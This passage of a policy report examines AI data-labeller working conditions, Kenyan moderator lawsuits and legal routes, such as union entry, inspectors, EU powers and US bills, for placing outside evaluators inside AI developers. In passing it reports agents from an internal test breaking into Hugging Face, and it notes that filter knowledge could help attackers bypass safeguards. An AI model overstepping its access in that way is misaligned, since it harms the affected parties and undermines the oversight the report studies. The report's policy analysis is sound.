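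### Retaliation claims in Kenya

Moderators in Kenya have gone to court instead. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued in 2022 and alleges that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. In 2023 about 185 other dismissed moderators brought a second case. They allege that a blacklist kept them from getting jobs at Majorel, the vendor to which Meta moved the work, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

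Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and did not directly employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and let both cases go ahead. But it refused to keep in force an earlier order that had suspended the dismissals and required the companies to continue paying salaries.

Progress since then has been slow. The labour court postponed rulings in February 2026, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. It later ordered a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination, which allAfrica presented as a victory for the moderators, although the order was only procedural. The larger case returned to court on 19 October (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026). Thirty more former moderators have sued, and one alleges that managers intimidated staff and dismissed anyone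 who did not comply (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

Four years after Motaung sued, the retaliation claims remain unproven. Sama has defended its practices, saying it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Majorel's Kenyan business, also a defendant, is now associated with Teleperformance, so Teleperformance has not avoided disputes over organising despite its agreement with UNI.

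Vendors' workers also depend on the client's business. In April 2026 Sama issued a layoff notice covering 1,108 staff after Meta ended a major contract. Workers who know they could lose their jobs this way may hesitate to report a problem that would embarrass the client, even if their own managers would never punish them for it.

### Fairwork's assessments

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, has assessed Sama and many other companies that organise digital work, scoring them on pay, working conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its researchers interview workers separately from managers, read public documents and ask the company for evidence. They do not try to interview a representative sample of workers.

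Fairwork has no right of entry, so it can see a company's internal records only if the company cooperates. Its principles also cover how companies treat workers, not whether a model's safeguards work, so perfect scores for all of Anthropic's vendors would have been no evidence that the filters were on.

### When labour conditions matter for AI safety

Evidence about working conditions and evidence about AI safety overlap less than their shared setting might suggest.

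| Finding | What it shows about working conditions | What it shows about AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors used models without filters | Nothing | A safeguard failed |
| Vendors screened recruits poorly | Little | Dangerous people could have got access |
| A vendor dismissed workers for organising | Retaliation | Workers may be afraid to report flaws |
| Workers had low pay and poor support | Bad conditions | Possibly careless ratings, which need a separate check |

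Retaliation is the strongest connection to safety commitments, because a labeller who fears dismissal may not report a missing filter or a shared password. But the Kenyan claims concern people who moderated Facebook and are little evidence of how Anthropic's vendors treat labellers, so an evaluator would have to interview those labellers separately.

Poor pay may also affect a model if tired or rushed workers give unreliable ratings. An evaluator could test this by having several vendors rate the same answers and checking whether error rates vary with pay and workload. Without such a test, low wages justify criticising a developer but are not evidence that its model is unsafe.

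Developers could make it easier for contractors to report safety problems by letting them contact an outside evaluator directly and forbidding vendors from punishing anyone who does. Anthropic learned of the stolen API key from an outside tip, so it has seen how useful such reports can be.

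## Can the law require AI developers to admit outsiders?

Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement and have no legal right to stay. Anthropic also chooses what goes into its published reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A law could take some of these choices from developers by giving unions a right of entry, sending in government inspectors or requiring each company to admit a private evaluator.

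### Union entry in three countries

New Zealand and Australia have long given unions a statutory right to enter workplaces, and the United Kingdom legislated for one in December 2025.

| | New Zealand | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Employment Relations Act 2000 | Fair Work Act 2009 | Employment Rights Act 2025 |
| Who may enter | A union representative | A union official with a permit from the workplace tribunal | An official of an independent union, under an access agreement |
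| Notice | No fixed period, but the visit must be at a reasonable time | Usually at least 24 hours | Set by the agreement |
| Contact with workers | Conversations at work, without loss of pay | Discussions during breaks; interviews with willing workers about a suspected breach | Meetings and online contact |
| Records | Pay and time records of workers who authorise it | Records relevant to the suspected breach | No right to inspect |
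| Refusal | Financial penalty | Financial penalty | An order from a state arbitration body, then a fine |

In New Zealand, a union can enter a workplace without the employer's consent if a collective agreement covers staff there or the union is bargaining for one. Otherwise it must ask, and the employer may not unreasonably refuse. Australia's tribunal can waive the notice a union must normally give before entering if it thinks a warning might lead someone to destroy or hide evidence. But if an Australian employer and a union cannot agree on a room for interviews, the union must use the room where staff take their breaks, which offers little privacy.

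Under the UK law, a union asks the employer for an access agreement. If the two sides fail to agree, the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body, can impose one. The government planned to bring these provisions into force in October 2026. They could matter at Google DeepMind, where some London staff have sought to join the Communication Workers Union.

None of these laws would let a union check whether a model had passed its safety tests. For example, an Australian union official can investigate only suspected breaches of workplace law that affect one of their members. Union entry could help verify that a developer doesn't retaliate against staff, but it would provide little direct evidence about procedures or models. It would also have limited reach at first, because few AI researchers belong to a union.

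### Why American unions cannot rely on the same right

American employers can generally keep outside union organisers off their property. In *Lechmere v. NLRB* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed an exception only where a union has no other reasonable way to reach the workers, as in a remote logging camp.

A 1975 California regulation went further for farms, letting union organisers onto a grower's land for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Organisers entered Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower, in 2015, and the company and another grower sued.

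In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a California regulation giving unions access to growers' land took the growers' property. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when a government takes property for public use, and California had paid nothing. The majority reasoned that the right to keep people out is a basic part of owning land, so a law that lets a union in is a taking even if the union comes for only a few hours. The dissenters saw a temporary right of entry as ordinary regulation, which requires compensation only if the regulation goes too far.

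The majority listed some kinds of entry that do not count as takings:

- isolated trespasses, as opposed to a continuing right to enter
- entry that property law has traditionally allowed, for example to prevent a disaster or carry out a lawful search
- access that a government requires in return for a benefit such as a licence, if the condition is proportionate and related to the purpose of the licence

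The majority said that government health and safety inspections would generally fall within these exceptions. Without the exceptions, the ruling would have threatened inspections of everything from restaurants to nuclear plants.

### What Cedar Point implies for AI developers

A law that gave union organisers a right to enter AI companies' offices would closely resemble California's regulation, so the government would probably have to compensate the companies. A right of entry for government safety inspectors would be much easier to defend legally.

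Private evaluators are harder to classify. A team embedded with a developer every working day would spend far more time on its property than the union organisers, who could come for at most 360 hours a year. But the evaluators would be checking for dangers to the public, whereas the Court noted that the union's access was unrelated to any risk the farms posed. A government that licensed the evaluators and received their reports could plausibly argue that they were inspecting on its behalf.

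Congress could strengthen its position by licensing advanced AI and making access a condition of the licence. The legal question would then be whether permission to release a model is a special benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins is not such a benefit. It had treated permission to sell pesticides differently in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), because pesticides are dangerous. A developer might argue that its software is more like raisins, but that would be harder to argue if the developer had warned of catastrophic risks.

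A mandate could also avoid much of the problem by not requiring entry, since *Cedar Point* concerns physical access to property. An evaluator who reads logs over a secure connection and meets engineers in a rented office does not enter the developer's premises. Trade secrets would still raise a constitutional question, because *Monsanto* also established that they can count as property. A law would therefore need to specify which information an evaluator may publish.

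### Inspectors who can question staff privately

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 already lets US federal inspectors enter a workplace and "question privately" any employer or employee. This power covers dangers to workers, not to the public, but Congress could copy the wording into an AI law.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer can require federal workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant before entering. A judge can grant one without evidence of a specific violation if the inspection follows a neutral plan, but the delay gives the employer time to prepare. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, including mining and gun dealing. AI is not yet one of them, which is another reason to make access a condition of a licence.

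Anthropic compares METR's access to that of resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stations teams of examiners at the largest ones for years at a time. These examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank may not punish an employee for telling a federal banking regulator about a possible violation.

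METR has no comparable legal powers, and Anthropic's staff have no statutory protection for talking to it. But METR can publish its findings about Anthropic, while bank examiners' reports are confidential and a bank is not allowed to release its own. Copying bank supervision exactly would give evaluators of AI developers much stronger access rights, but could leave the public knowing less about what they found.

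Bank supervision also shows that examiners can have enough power and still not use it. To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. According to the OCC's own 2017 review, its examiners had learned by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives and raised them with a senior executive. The review found no evidence that the examiners investigated further. The bank first paid federal penalties over the accounts in 2016.

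Some financial companies could choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that it answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision instead of the OCC. The Office of Thrift Supervision was widely seen as more lenient, and Congress later abolished it. AI laws that let developers pick among licensed evaluators could likewise allow them to choose a lenient one.

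### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect answers.

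Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if those documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger that could affect the EU on a large scale. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The developer has to provide access through an interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code.

Neither article mentions interviews with staff or visits to offices. The drafters could have followed the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, which lets the Commission interview anyone who consents, enter a large platform's premises and ask its staff to explain facts and documents. Under the AI Act, the Commission could send a developer written questions about a shortened safety test. But it has no express power to interview the engineer who ran the test, so managers could write the answers.

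Under European law, a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some American bills propose fines of $1 million a day. For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a year of refusal under the American bills would cost $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue. A developer might accept either fine to keep a damaging secret, so the power to block a model's release is probably the stronger threat.

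### Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. Developers can skip the external tests if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to comply with the Act.

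The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, access may count as appropriate if it matches best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. They suggest a level of access for each standard:

| Standard in the Code | Proposed access to the model | Proposed information |
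|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Ask questions and read the outputs | Minimal |
| State of the art | See some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial |
| More innovative | See all internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive |

The lowest level of access would not include fine-tuning, which METR also lacked when it tested GPT-4. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think this level might suit a minor update, and the highest level a model with a large jump in abilities. But the Code does not require developers to adopt their proposals.

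The time external evaluators get varies just as much, from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the highest proposed level of access covers models, documents and time, but includes no right to interview employees. The Code therefore helps outsiders check claims about a model's abilities more than claims about what happened inside the company.

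### State rules in America

California has begun to build an auditing system but does not yet require AI developers to use it. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), two laws were signed in 2026: SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Neither these laws nor SB 53 gives evaluators a right of entry.

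On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not law. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

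Illinois is the furthest ahead on compulsory audits. Developers there will need an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House accord is voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

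### The federal proposals

In early December 2026, three bills to regulate advanced AI were before Congress or in draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Amodei's plan outlines principles for a bill.

| Proposal | Who would enter | Consequences for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators, embedded in the company | Civil penalties for violations; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
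| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by the government | Civil or criminal penalties; the government can suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without government approval |
| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators, as well as testers from agencies or licensed firms | The government can block training or release |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and two Democrats published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as setting minimum rules that states could add to. Under the bill, evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before release. Testing before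 internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing. Under the original version, verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. If they found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

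In September, Senator Adam Schiff called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). His MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. This would discourage developers from turning verifiers away, because those that did would struggle to get approval. The licence requirement also makes the bill the most likely of the three to satisfy *Cedar Point*.

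Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists embedded evaluators as one of five elements that any AI safety law should have. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). State agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

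The accounts of the four proposals, in Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills and Common Dreams' summary of Amodei's plan, don't mention private interviews. The closest precedent is the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The maximum fine would have been $1 million per violation per day. But access to personnel doesn't guarantee private interviews, since a company lawyer could be in the room when an auditor interviews an engineer.

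A 2025 Senate bill would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights for federal testing, and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The government would have a great deal to test but no particular way to find out what staff knew.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for AI charters, modelled on the licensing of national banks, is the only one that gives unions a major role. It would require companies to recognise and bargain with a union and to give a union representative a board seat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A union inside the company would not need the right of entry for organisers that the Supreme Court ruled on, and it could tell evaluators where to look.

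### Secrets and security

Developers have good reason to worry about compulsory access, because evaluators who can retrain a model or study its filters learn how to get around them and could help attackers if they leaked this knowledge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and on-site reading rooms. They acknowledge that these measures take up staff time, which may be scarce.

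Government inspectors have some advantages in protecting developers' secrets. They do not move between competing clients, and a federal employee who improperly discloses a trade secret commits a crime. But putting inspectors from one agency inside every leading developer would create a single target for foreign spies. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material on each company's own systems, as Anthropic does with METR.

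Companies also limit voluntary access to protect their secrets. As Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect. A law would not remove this motive, but it could let a regulator or judge, rather than the company, decide whether a particular secret justified keeping an evaluator out.

### Who would control the evaluators?

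The companies that could lose the most from a law are also helping to write it. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that each developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A rating and assignment system would match evaluators with developers to stop companies from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This system resembles the random assignment that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, and it would be a good addition to any of the bills that rely on private verifiers.

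But in October a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Amodei's November plan is stronger, which suggests criticism had some effect. It is still risky to let a developer draft the terms of its own inspection.

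Replacing private verifiers with government staff would not guarantee independence. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the Commerce Department's existing AI testing office is not independent of industry influence. The bank examiners at Wells Fargo were government employees too. A system that used both government staff and private verifiers would be harder to capture than one that used either alone. For example, government inspectors could hold the right of entry and bring in private experts the developer did not choose, which is close to what Article 92 allows in Europe.

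Evaluators also lack agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner piece cites the same gap to argue for private verifiers, which it says could develop new tests faster than a government office. That argument is reasonable for testing models but weaker for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, which inspectors can do by comparing records and asking people what happened.

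A mandate could also encourage developers to promise less. Zvi points out that Anthropic already has a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its fuller safety policy. If inspectors could check only the compliance document, lawyers would have a strong reason to keep it vague. The SAFE AI Act would limit this problem because the government would set the standards instead of the company.

Even so, only a legal duty would reliably bind a developer that does not want embedded evaluators. According to InfoCom, Amodei similarly argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

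### How soon could a law take effect?

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 and 56 seats in the new Congress, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they could need as many as 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

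California can act without the president's signature. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to California's plans than a federal law overriding them. If the state requires developers to let private evaluators into their offices, *Cedar Point* is an obvious case for the companies to cite.
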